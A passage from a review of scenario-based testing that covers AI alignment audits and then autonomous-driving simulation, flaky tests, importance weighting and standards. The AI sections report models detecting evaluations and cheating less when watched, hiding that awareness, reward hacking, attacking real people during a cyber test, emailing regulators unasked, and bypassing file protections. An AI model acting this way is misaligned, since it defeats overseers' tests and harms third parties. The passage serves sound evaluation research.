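The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, whereas the elicitation rate depends on a threshold. A judge could rank transcripts in the same order as people and still score the borderline ones a point too high, which would count every 6 as a success. Gupta and colleagues partly checked this and found that the judge and the human labels agreed most consistently on the lowest and highest scores.

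The choice of auditor can matter more. For one trait, growing more cheerful over a conversation, the gap between the quirky model and the ordinary one was about 1 point with GPT-5 as auditor and about 6 points with other auditors using the same scenarios. The auditor's reasoning effort also affected how four Claude models ranked on bias towards themselves, although Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration.

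Sample sizes can mislead too. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 conversations consists of ten scenarios plus four variations on each. If all the variations of a scenario gave the same result, the 50 conversations would contain no more information than ten.

### When the target suspects a test

A language model may infer that it is in a test because a simulated company's emails are too tidy, and change its behavior. The results may then not show how it behaves in real use. A car's driving software can make errors when a simulator's images are poor, but it would not normally behave differently just because it was in a simulator.

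The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

This makes it very hard to treat good behaviour in that test as a sample of ordinary behaviour. If a tester kept only the conversations without such reasoning, a thousand conversations would leave 40. Even if none of those 40 contained a bad act, the true rate of bad acts could plausibly be as high as 7%. If the tester could use all thousand and none contained a bad act, the limit would be 0.3%. The 40 might also be unusual scenarios that do not represent the rest.

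In 96% of cases, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in a test, but this does not show that it believed it was being tested or that it behaved differently. The figure alone also doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real work, because the model might raise the possibility just as often in real tasks.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something different. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and counted transcripts in which treating the situation as a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour.

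A model's output does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The model's predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions, so models can mention their suspicions less often even as they get better at recognising tests.

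The most direct way to measure the effect is to run the same scenario with and without a cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. If a model cheated 7% of the time when it suspected a test and 34% of the time when it didn't, and it suspected a test 96% of the time, an audit would report a cheating rate of about 8% instead of 34%.

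The experiment took only a few days and the result comes from one environment, so peralice calls it very tentative, but a wider comparison supports it. Across a set of tasks built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak grading about equally, which a ranking based only on the purpose-built tasks would not have shown.

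Earlier work at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found that models behave badly less often when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful acts became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being in a test and less common when they added it.

Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues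 therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Extra computation and real scaffolds

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of making Petri's scenarios more realistic. The measure of success is the realism win rate, which is how often an instance of the target model, given an audit transcript and a real one, picks the audit transcript as more realistic. The rate would be 50% if the model could not tell them apart.

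The first method, critique refinement, uses more computation for each of the auditor's actions. The auditor writes four candidate actions. An instance of the target model criticises each one and the auditor revises it, for two rounds. The target model then compares the four revised candidates in pairs until one is left.

The other method, DISH, is for coding tasks. It runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool descriptions are real. The table shows the win rates. The results in the two pairs of columns come from different scenarios, 149 for critique refinement and 24 for DISH.

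| Target | Petri | + critique refinement | Petri, coding | + DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Using both methods together worked better than using either alone in the coding tasks. With either method alone, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the real transcript more than 90% of the time.

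Critique refinement also selects actions with the same model that later measures realism, so some of the gain may be specific to that model's judgments. Two other models used as judges provide some independent support. They found that the targets voiced less suspicion, although GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with.

The refined audits also drifted from their seed instructions. The drift was greatest with GPT-5.5, whose critiques mentioned the purpose of the test in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The audits became longer and more gradual, with less obvious harm. The score for concerning behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in the ordinary audits had been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator when no human was available to consult. The refined audits did not create that situation. We can't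 attribute the change in scores to reduced suspicion, because the situations had changed as well.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computation to run longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30. Picking the worst branch of each conversation produced more concerning behaviour than critique refinement, but the transcripts were less realistic. They recommend longer audits for finding as much bad behaviour as possible, and refinement when models might be adapting to the test.

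### Continuing a real session

An auditor can start from a real session instead of inventing an entire scenario. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 public sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. A language model picked a natural place to cut each session, and an auditor continued it for up to three exchanges. Judges scored only what the agent being tested did after the cut.

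The three scenarios tested whether the agent would exceed its instructions. In one, the user only asks questions, so the agent has no reason to change any code. In another, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's login is in a nearby file. In the third, a file the agent needs to edit is read-only. Across three targets, the scenarios produced 900 audits.

Against a separate set of real sessions, the continuations had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits that Petri built from scratch for the same three scenarios. Across the 900 audits, no target said outright that it was in a test. Five audits contained an unclear remark, as did one of the 100 real sessions.

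The near-tie is less impressive than it looks, because each continued transcript still contains the real session up to the cut, and a judge could miss an unnatural ending to a long, genuine conversation. Comparing only the invented turns with the real ones they replaced would be a harder test. The win rates also come from only ten sessions, and those account for 92% of the variation between audits. The low rate of stated suspicion covers all 900 audits, but as the Opus 4.6 figures show, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

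The 0.42 is not comparable with the 26% for Sonnet 4.6 either. Lim and Neo used a different judge and different real transcripts, and even their from-scratch audits scored higher than 26%.

### ANCHOR's realism tools

Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, test whether coding agents will help a persistent malicious user, with tasks based on US court cases. They gave their auditor three tools for building a realistic workplace: one sets up the project's instructions, one creates ordinary files such as expense reports, and one simulates internal company applications. They tried these on Claude Haiku 4.5 with 30 tasks per condition:

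| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the harmful task | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Scale of possible harm | 65.7 | 83.7 |
| Average of the two | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| Going beyond the request | 29.6 | 55.2 |

All the scores are out of 100, and the agent refused none of the tasks in either condition. The average rose slightly, with one component falling by 10 points and the other rising by 18. Song and Qi conclude that realistic surroundings amplify the risk. But the comparison measures harm, not realism, and the tools also gave the agent more files and applications to work with. An agent with a simulated company database can build something more elaborate whether or not it believes the company exists.

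### Human ratings

For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) made 904 scenarios, partly with Bloom and Petri, and had people review the generated ones before including them. They then asked 100 participants to rate 100 of the scenarios from 1 to 5, with five ratings for each. The overall realism score was 4.10.

That score averages five questions. The two closest to realism as this field usually means it, naturalness (3.91) and plausibility (3.86), average about 3.9. The other three are clarity of the user's intent (4.35), importance (4.23) and fit with the behaviour under test (4.17). Petrova and Burden attribute the lower plausibility score partly to deliberately adversarial scenarios.

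A good human rating also doesn't mean that a scenario will fool a model. The raters judged each scenario by itself, whereas a win rate comes from comparing it with a real transcript, which makes small differences easier to notice. People may also miss clues that a model picks up. Human ratings are more useful for judging whether a situation is worth testing.

### What the auditor has read

The auditor's prompt can change the results even when the target and the behaviour stay the same. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on coding agents with four combinations of auditor and target, usually 20 times per condition. They studied three behaviours: following harmful instructions, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible coding task.

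Some auditors could browse a real codebase for inspiration. The reward hacking score then dropped from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8, on a scale of 1 to 10, in the two combinations where it had been high enough to fall. Other auditors received transcripts of the target working on a related benchmark. The score then rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

Slater and colleagues found most of the same increase when they gave auditors only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, so learning the target's weaknesses from the transcripts probably doesn't explain most of it. The abstract probably gave the auditor a clearer idea of what reward hacking is and how to set up a situation that invites it. The increase did not appear when they framed the same behaviour differently, and neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two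 behaviours.

A change from 1.7 to 6.1 is about half of the scale, while the gap between the best and worst models in Anthropic's pilot was less than a third. The pilot averaged over many behaviours, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer who tested two models with differently briefed auditors could easily mistake the effect of the briefing for a difference between the models. Gupta and colleagues say researchers should always cite Bloom's results with the configuration that produced them. Researchers should also report everything the auditor can read.

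### Bad acts that the auditor was told to seek

Many auditors are instructed to elicit a particular bad behavior, which raises the question of what that behavior shows when it occurs. Petrova and Burden argue for testing models under pressure, in scenarios where behaving well has a downside, because a model may say that honesty matters and still lie to avoid admitting a mistake. Pressure also saves time. If a model does something dangerous in one ordinary session out of 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some real users are also insistent or malicious, so the model will face pressure in deployment too.

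The argument for neutral observation is that an auditor told to find a problem may write a scenario that naturally leads to only one outcome. Lim and Neo's auditors used a prompt from another framework, Gram, that instructs them to observe rather than attack, partly because heavy-handed pressure can reveal that the scenario is a test.

In Anthropic's study of whistleblowing, the auditor gave the target model a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of a company's wrongdoing among the files. Some models reported the company to outsiders. When Anthropic removed the instructions that allowed the model to act independently, GPT-5's whistleblowing score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may be following familiar story patterns more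 than trying to prevent harm.

The idea of an avoidable collision applies quite well to these tests. If every manager is complicit and nobody else is available, the target can only take drastic action or do nothing, and either choice is weak evidence of how it would behave in an ordinary office. If the target emails a regulator when it could have asked a responsible person, the failure is much clearer.

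Some tests go further and instruct the model to cause harm. In Bloom's sabotage scenarios, for example, the system prompt gives the target a hidden harmful goal. Gupta and colleagues say that this measures the model's ability to carry out sabotage, not its tendency to do so unprompted. A high score therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model would commit sabotage on its own initiative.

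A test that applies pressure can show that a bad act is possible, and running the same scenario without the pressure shows how much the pressure contributed. Anthropic's whistleblowing study did this by removing one element at a time. Lim and Neo instead added an explicit rule against bypassing file protections to the project's instructions. Two of their three target models then completely stopped bypassing the protections, but Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, continued. Nobody had pressed it to break the rule, so its failure is harder to attribute to the auditor.

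## From simulated failures to claims about real risk

An avoidable, realistic failure may still happen only in the simulator that produced it, and some failures do not recur even there. To draw conclusions about a real vehicle, a team therefore has to check that the failures come from the vehicle's software, and then it needs to know how often the situations that lead to them arise on the road.

### Running the same scenario again

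Testers usually assume that a simulator will repeat a run exactly given the same scenario and random seed. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin checked this in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* by running 220 standard scenarios ten times each in the CARLA simulator, with a neural network called TransFuser++ driving the tested car. In 96 scenarios (44%), the number of safety violations changed between runs. In one of these scenarios, another car cuts in on a three-lane motorway. In one run, that car got ahead of the tested car before changing lanes, and the severe crash that followed forced the tested car to stop. In another run, it changed lanes while still behind, and the tested car recovered from a milder collision and finished its route.

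The 44% includes any scenario that failed every time but with different numbers of violations, so fewer than 96 may have switched between passing and failing. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied. That experiment also used a different driving agent and easier scenarios, so the difference cannot be attributed to the simulator alone.

In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs already differed within the first three sensor observations, which suggests that the cause lies in how the simulator sets up a scenario. The differences then grew. Osikowicz and colleagues compare two runs by multiplying together the similarities of all their sensor observations and driving commands, and after 12 seconds the average product was below 10%. The individual differences can still be small, because 12 seconds contain 480 observations and commands, and an average match of 99.5%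 is enough to produce that figure ($0.995^{480} \approx 0.09$). Differences that small were evidently enough to change the outcome of many runs. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect rounding errors and parallel tasks that finish in a varying order. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a mobile robot among its unstable test systems, so the problem is not limited to cars.

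Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted how many tests changed verdict when repeated. They ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving system. The share of tests that both passed and failed ranged from 1%, in a simple lane-keeping task, to 74%, for keeping a safe distance from other cars in the BeamNG simulator. With the driving system Pylot, running 1,000 tests once each revealed violations of the safe distance in 19 tests, and running them ten times each revealed violations in 66. They counted 64 tests that changed verdict, which leaves about two that failed every time.

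Their results for CARLA's built-in controller are harder to reconcile. In 611 of 1,000 tests, the controller broke the lane-keeping requirement at least once in ten runs, but only 60 tests passed in some runs and failed in others. The remaining 550 or so must have failed in all ten runs and should fail in any single run, yet running each test once found 203 failures.

Instability matters more in a search than in a random sample because the search keeps whatever failed. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each have a 5% chance of failing through timing noise alone. Running each one once produces about 50 apparent failures, and about 47 of those will pass if rerun. Only the reruns count as evidence of how reliably a scenario fails, because every scenario the search kept had failed its first run. Even five failures in five reruns do not show that a scenario always fails, since one that fails 55% of the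 time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all five.

Some unstable tests are still useful. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 of them and found only one that was physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In 28, the runs differed in ordinary ways, such as a car hitting another vehicle in some runs and narrowly missing it in others. Real traffic never repeats exactly either, so a driving system that crashes in three runs out of ten has a weakness worth investigating. The other 11 are more doubtful. In most of them, the tested car suddenly began to spin. Amini and colleagues regard these runs as meaningful because a controller can become unstable when its inputs are noisy or badly timed, but the bad timing may come from the simulator.

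Repeated runs take a long time. A Pylot test took 5.6 minutes on average, so running 1,000 such tests ten times each would take about 39 days on one machine. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is unstable, with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.96. A tester could use such a classifier to rerun only the tests it flags as unstable.

### Repeating failures in other simulators

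Rerunning a test does not reveal a mistake that the simulator makes every time. For example, if the simulated tyres always have too little grip, the car will leave the road in every run. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, therefore count a failure as valid only if it occurs in three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey). They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. Each test was a road made of five segments, and the car failed if it strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane.

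Sorokin and colleagues' method, MultiSim, is an evolutionary search that runs every road in two simulators. It looks for roads on which the car strays far in both, by similar amounts, and which differ from the roads already found. They then reran a sample of the failures five times each in the third simulator, and a failure counted only if it recurred in all five runs. They compared MultiSim with searches in a single simulator, and with an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then reruns each one's tests in the other. None of these methods uses a language model.

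| Search method | Valid failures | Failures that did not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 47% | 53% |
| Two separate searches, then exchanged | 65% | 35% |
| Two simulators together (MultiSim) | 70% | 30% |

More than half of the failures found with a single simulator did not recur in another. This is a serious problem for the scenario generators described earlier, most of which report results from one simulator. The averages also combine very different results for individual networks. When MultiSim used BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures it found for one network also occurred in Udacity, compared with only 25% for another.

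MultiSim's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two new simulators, but a MultiSim failure had to recur in only one, because it had already occurred in two during the search. If each new simulator independently confirmed 69% of failures, both would confirm about 47%, which matches the single-simulator result. The initial searches may therefore have found failures that were equally likely to be valid, with MultiSim removing some of the false ones earlier. MultiSim still helps developers, because fewer of the failures it reports are false. But for the network DAVE-2, a search in the Udacity simulator alone found about as many valid failures as the best MultiSim pair.

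Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect in the driving system, but the simulators may share a mistake. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies, while BeamNG models how a vehicle's parts deform. A real failure that depends on this deformation would occur only in BeamNG, so the three-simulator rule would classify it as invalid. Agreement among the simulators is good evidence that a failure does not come from a quirk of one of them, but when they differ, the results do not show which is right.

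The same check would work for scenarios from a language model if every simulator can run the file. It is harder with other traffic than on an empty road, because each simulator's traffic model may move the surrounding cars differently. For language-model agents, the equivalent check is to repeat the failure with a different auditor.

### Mixing cheap and detailed simulation

Running every scenario in several simulators multiplies the testing time. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) instead combines a fast simulator with a detailed one. The fast one gives the driving software the exact positions of other road users and uses a simple model of the car's motion. The detailed one simulates sensors and physics, and its tests take 1.8 to 4 times as long.

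The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The two gave the same verdict in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini, a small version of the Autoware driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Nearly all the matches were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When they disagreed, the simulator that needs less computing power had usually missed a failure.

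SimFusion trains a classifier on these results to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. During the search, it sends a scenario to the faster simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise to the detailed one. The table shows the average number of failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Within each row, all methods had the same search time. The surrogate is a statistical model that predicts some results without running a simulation.

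| Task | Cheap only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Not all of these failures were collisions. In the pedestrian task, the car failed if it came within a metre of the pedestrian while moving, and in the lane-change task it could also fail by not reaching its goal.

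Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gains to the classifier rather than to having two simulators, because SimFusion found 17% to 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random. But most of the improvement in the FrenetiX task did not need the classifier. SimFusion found 44 failures there, 22% more than random choice, so random choice found about 36 ($44/1.22$), while the detailed simulator alone found 16. Speed does not fully explain the gains either, because in the cut-in task SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the detailed-only search in the same time but still found over a third more failures.

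The passes are less trustworthy than the failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the more detailed one. In the pedestrian task 20% failed, and in the lane-change task 16% did. These missed failures are acceptable in a tool for finding faults, since it found more faults anyway, but counting the passes as evidence that the car is safe would be a serious error.

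### From the simulator to a physical vehicle

All four driving studies above compare simulations with other simulations. SimFusion treats the detailed simulator's results as ground truth, but did not repeat the simulated failures on a track. Track tests would have been possible in principle, since a Lexus at the University of Tartu runs Autoware Mini and a Volkswagen van at the Technical University of Munich runs FrenetiX.

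Evidence from other machines suggests such a check is worthwhile. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and Rohrbach, 2024) notes that drones have behaved differently in simulated and real tests. The flight tests of ACAS Xa, described in the first section, helped its developers correct their simulation tools.

A useful track test would repeat a random sample of the simulated failures, with inflatable or foam targets in place of other road users. It would also repeat a sample of the passes, to find failures that the simulator misses. A small sample gives only a rough estimate, so if 14 of 20 simulated failures recur on the track, the share for the full set could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The most dangerous scenarios are the hardest to stage, so the sample will probably leave out some of the failures that matter most.

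### What a search says about frequency

Even if every failure recurs on a track, the share of failures among tests produced by a search for failures does not show how often the car will fail in use. In a dataset from Birchler and colleagues, 12,654 of 32,580 generated driving tests (39%) failed. But they used generators designed to produce failures and set the limit for leaving the lane at a value that gave fairly balanced numbers of passes and failures. A different limit would have given a different percentage for the same car on the same roads.

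A real failure rate is an average over the situations the car meets. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen kilometre of driving contains situation $x$, and let $F(x)$ be the chance that the car fails in it. Then

$$P_{\text{real}} = \sum_x p(x)\,F(x)$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities such as speed. A search draws its scenarios from another distribution, $q(x)$, which favours the situations where it expects $F(x)$ to be high. The share of its runs that fail therefore estimates

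$$P_{\text{search}} = \sum_x q(x)\,F(x)$$

If both distributions are known, the team can correct for the difference by multiplying each failure by an importance weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \qquad\qquad \hat{P}_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it did not. A scenario that the search produces a thousand times as often as real traffic does has a weight of 0.001, so each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

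Suppose a search generates only very tight cut-ins, and 90 of 100 runs fail. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that their gaps and speeds match those of real tight cut-ins. Since the search always produces a tight cut-in, $q$ is 1 for the group, and the weight is the chance of meeting one in a kilometre of driving.

| Real tight cut-ins | Weight | Resulting failures |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 km | $10^{-3}$ | 900 per million km |
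| One per 100,000 km | $10^{-5}$ | 9 per million km |
| One per 10 million km | $10^{-7}$ | 9 per 100 million km |

The test result is the same in all three rows, but the real-world rates differ by a factor of 10,000. The rates would probably be even lower in practice, because a search tends to choose the worst gaps and speeds within a group.

The table also covers only tight cut-ins. If the car also fails once in 10,000 kilometres for some other reason, such as low sun, the total in the middle row is 109 failures per million kilometres instead of 9. Weighting cannot correct for this, because the search never produced low sun, so there are no such runs to weight. The method works only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever the car might fail in real driving.

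Very uneven weights cause another problem. If 99 runs have a weight of 0.01 and one has a weight of 10, that single run dominates the estimate. A common measure of the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which here is about 1.2. The team has paid for 100 simulations and learned about as much as it would from one.

### Why the weight is usually unknown for generated scenarios

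Both parts of the weight are hard to obtain for a scenario from a language model. The real frequency $p(x)$ has to come from traffic data, but the scenarios that make language models attractive are often missing from that data. A team can estimate how often cars cut in at 20 metres, but it will struggle to find out how often a police officer waves traffic through a red light in heavy rain while a cyclist overtakes on the right.

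The generator's own distribution, $q(x)$, is also hard to compute. A language model assigns a probability to each text it writes, but different texts can lead to the same simulation, as with "A lorry brakes sharply" and "a truck slams on its brakes". The team would have to add up the probabilities of every text that produces that simulation. The rest of the pipeline changes the distribution too. A checker rejects some drafts, a repair loop rewrites others, and a template fills in missing speeds. Many providers of commercial models also do not disclose the probabilities.

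In closed-loop generation, $q(x)$ changes in every round as new results enter the prompt. With a language model, the team usually doesn't know the distribution in each round, so it can't use that distribution to calculate each run's weight. Asking the model how common its scenario is doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is another estimate that needs checking against traffic data.

There is a way to use a language model and still estimate a rate. The model proposes kinds of situation, and ordinary code draws the speeds, gaps and weather from distributions measured in real traffic. The team then estimates a failure rate for each kind $k$ and combines them:

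$$P_{\text{real}} = \sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{failure} \mid k)$$

In the recorded traffic that *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* sorted, for example, overtaking appeared in 0.25% of driving segments. If a car failed in 4 of every 1,000 overtaking scenarios drawn in this way, overtaking would account for one failure in every 100,000 segments. Adding up these rates for every kind of scenario gives a complete total only if the kinds cover all of the car's driving, which depends on who writes the list. The total also depends on the simulator being right about each failure.

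### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a search or a test campaign finds nothing. Kalra and Paddock's calculation from the first section then gives an upper limit on the failure rate $r$ per test after $n$ independent tests:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a team that runs 3,000 representative tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 1 in 630.

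The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conditions of real use, that the car's software does not change during testing, and that the tests catch every failure. If the simulator and oracle together miss one failure in five, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800.

Searched tests do not meet these conditions. Even if they are harder than real driving, passing 3,000 of them does not by itself show that the car has a lower failure rate on the road. It would if every situation in which the car fails came up at least as often in the search as in real traffic. If $q(x) \ge p(x)$ wherever $F(x) > 0$, then $P_{\text{search}} \ge P_{\text{real}}$, and a limit on the first is also a limit on the second. But the team would have to know where the car fails in order to check this. For example, a search that only varies cut-ins would not reveal that the car drives into mattresses,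 however many tests it ran.

The tests also depend on each other, since a closed-loop generator writes new scenarios that resemble earlier ones. In the extreme case, 3,000 slight variations on ten scenarios contain about as much information as ten tests. Even if those ten were representative, passing all of them would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 26%.

Suppose a team finds 40 failures in 3,000 scenarios, corrects the software, and reruns the same scenarios without a failure. This is weak evidence of how the car would handle new scenarios, because the team used the old ones to correct the software. To apply the rule of three, the team would need 3,000 new scenarios that it had drawn from real driving conditions and not used during development.

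### What standards and regulations require

International standards already call for much of this evidence, though none was designed around language models. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot handle a situation, such as when a camera fails to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not hazardous, and calls for developers to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. A language model can help identify unknown hazards, but the number it finds does not show how many remain.

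Zhou and colleagues say that ISO 21448 and UN Regulation 157 (the source of the careful and competent driver described earlier) both direct testing towards situations that are representative and safety-critical. One set of tests can rarely be both. Representative tests are needed to estimate a failure rate, but most of them will be uneventful. Safety-critical tests find faults more quickly but are little help in estimating that rate.

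ISO 34502 describes a scenario-based safety evaluation for use during development. ISO (2022) limits the evaluation to motorways and similar roads with restricted access, and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. A companion standard, ISO 34505, gives methods for evaluating test cases. The criteria in ISO (2025) include a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, and how well the tests cover the requirements and operating conditions.

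On 7 October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, *Qualification of virtual test environments*, as a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard. According to Highways News's November 2026 article *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the specification covers how well the simulation environment performs, how it is developed, and how testers use it.

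According to the scope published by ISO (2026), the document sets criteria and procedures for assessing these environments in open-loop and closed-loop configurations. Here the terms describe whether the driving system's actions affect the simulated world, not how a generator writes scenarios. The scope excludes assessing individual models, such as those of a sensor or a vehicle's motion, and evaluating the driving system's performance. A simulator could therefore qualify and still run a worthless scenario, such as a cut-in that no driver could survive. An earlier summary on ISO's site includes tests that connect real hardware or a whole vehicle to the simulation, which could help relate simulated tests to physical ones.

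Regulators are also addressing the credibility of simulation. UN Regulation 185, which UNECE (2026) lists as adopted in June 2026, sets common rules for approving vehicles with automated driving systems. S&P Global reports that the new UN framework requires credible testing methods such as simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The accompanying UNECE (2026) guidance covers how to establish that a simulation is credible. An explanatory proposal from UNECE would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, within the limits of the simulation tools. The EU regulation on automated driving also sets criteria for judging manufacturers' virtual test results.

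According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027 and requires evidence of coverage. Foretellix has long promoted coverage-driven testing, so it has an interest in reading the regulation this way. A manufacturer that has to report coverage can use a language model to produce thousands of scenarios and raise the figure, so an assessor will need to ask who chose the categories and whether the scenarios ran as described.

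The scope of ISO/PAS 34506 does not mention tests written by language models. ISO 34502 dates from November 2022, six months before the first papers in Gao and Piccinini's chart of scenario generation with large pre-trained models. The general requirements still apply to such tests. A manufacturer that uses them would have to justify them by criteria like those in ISO 34505, and the hardest information to supply may be how often a scenario occurs.
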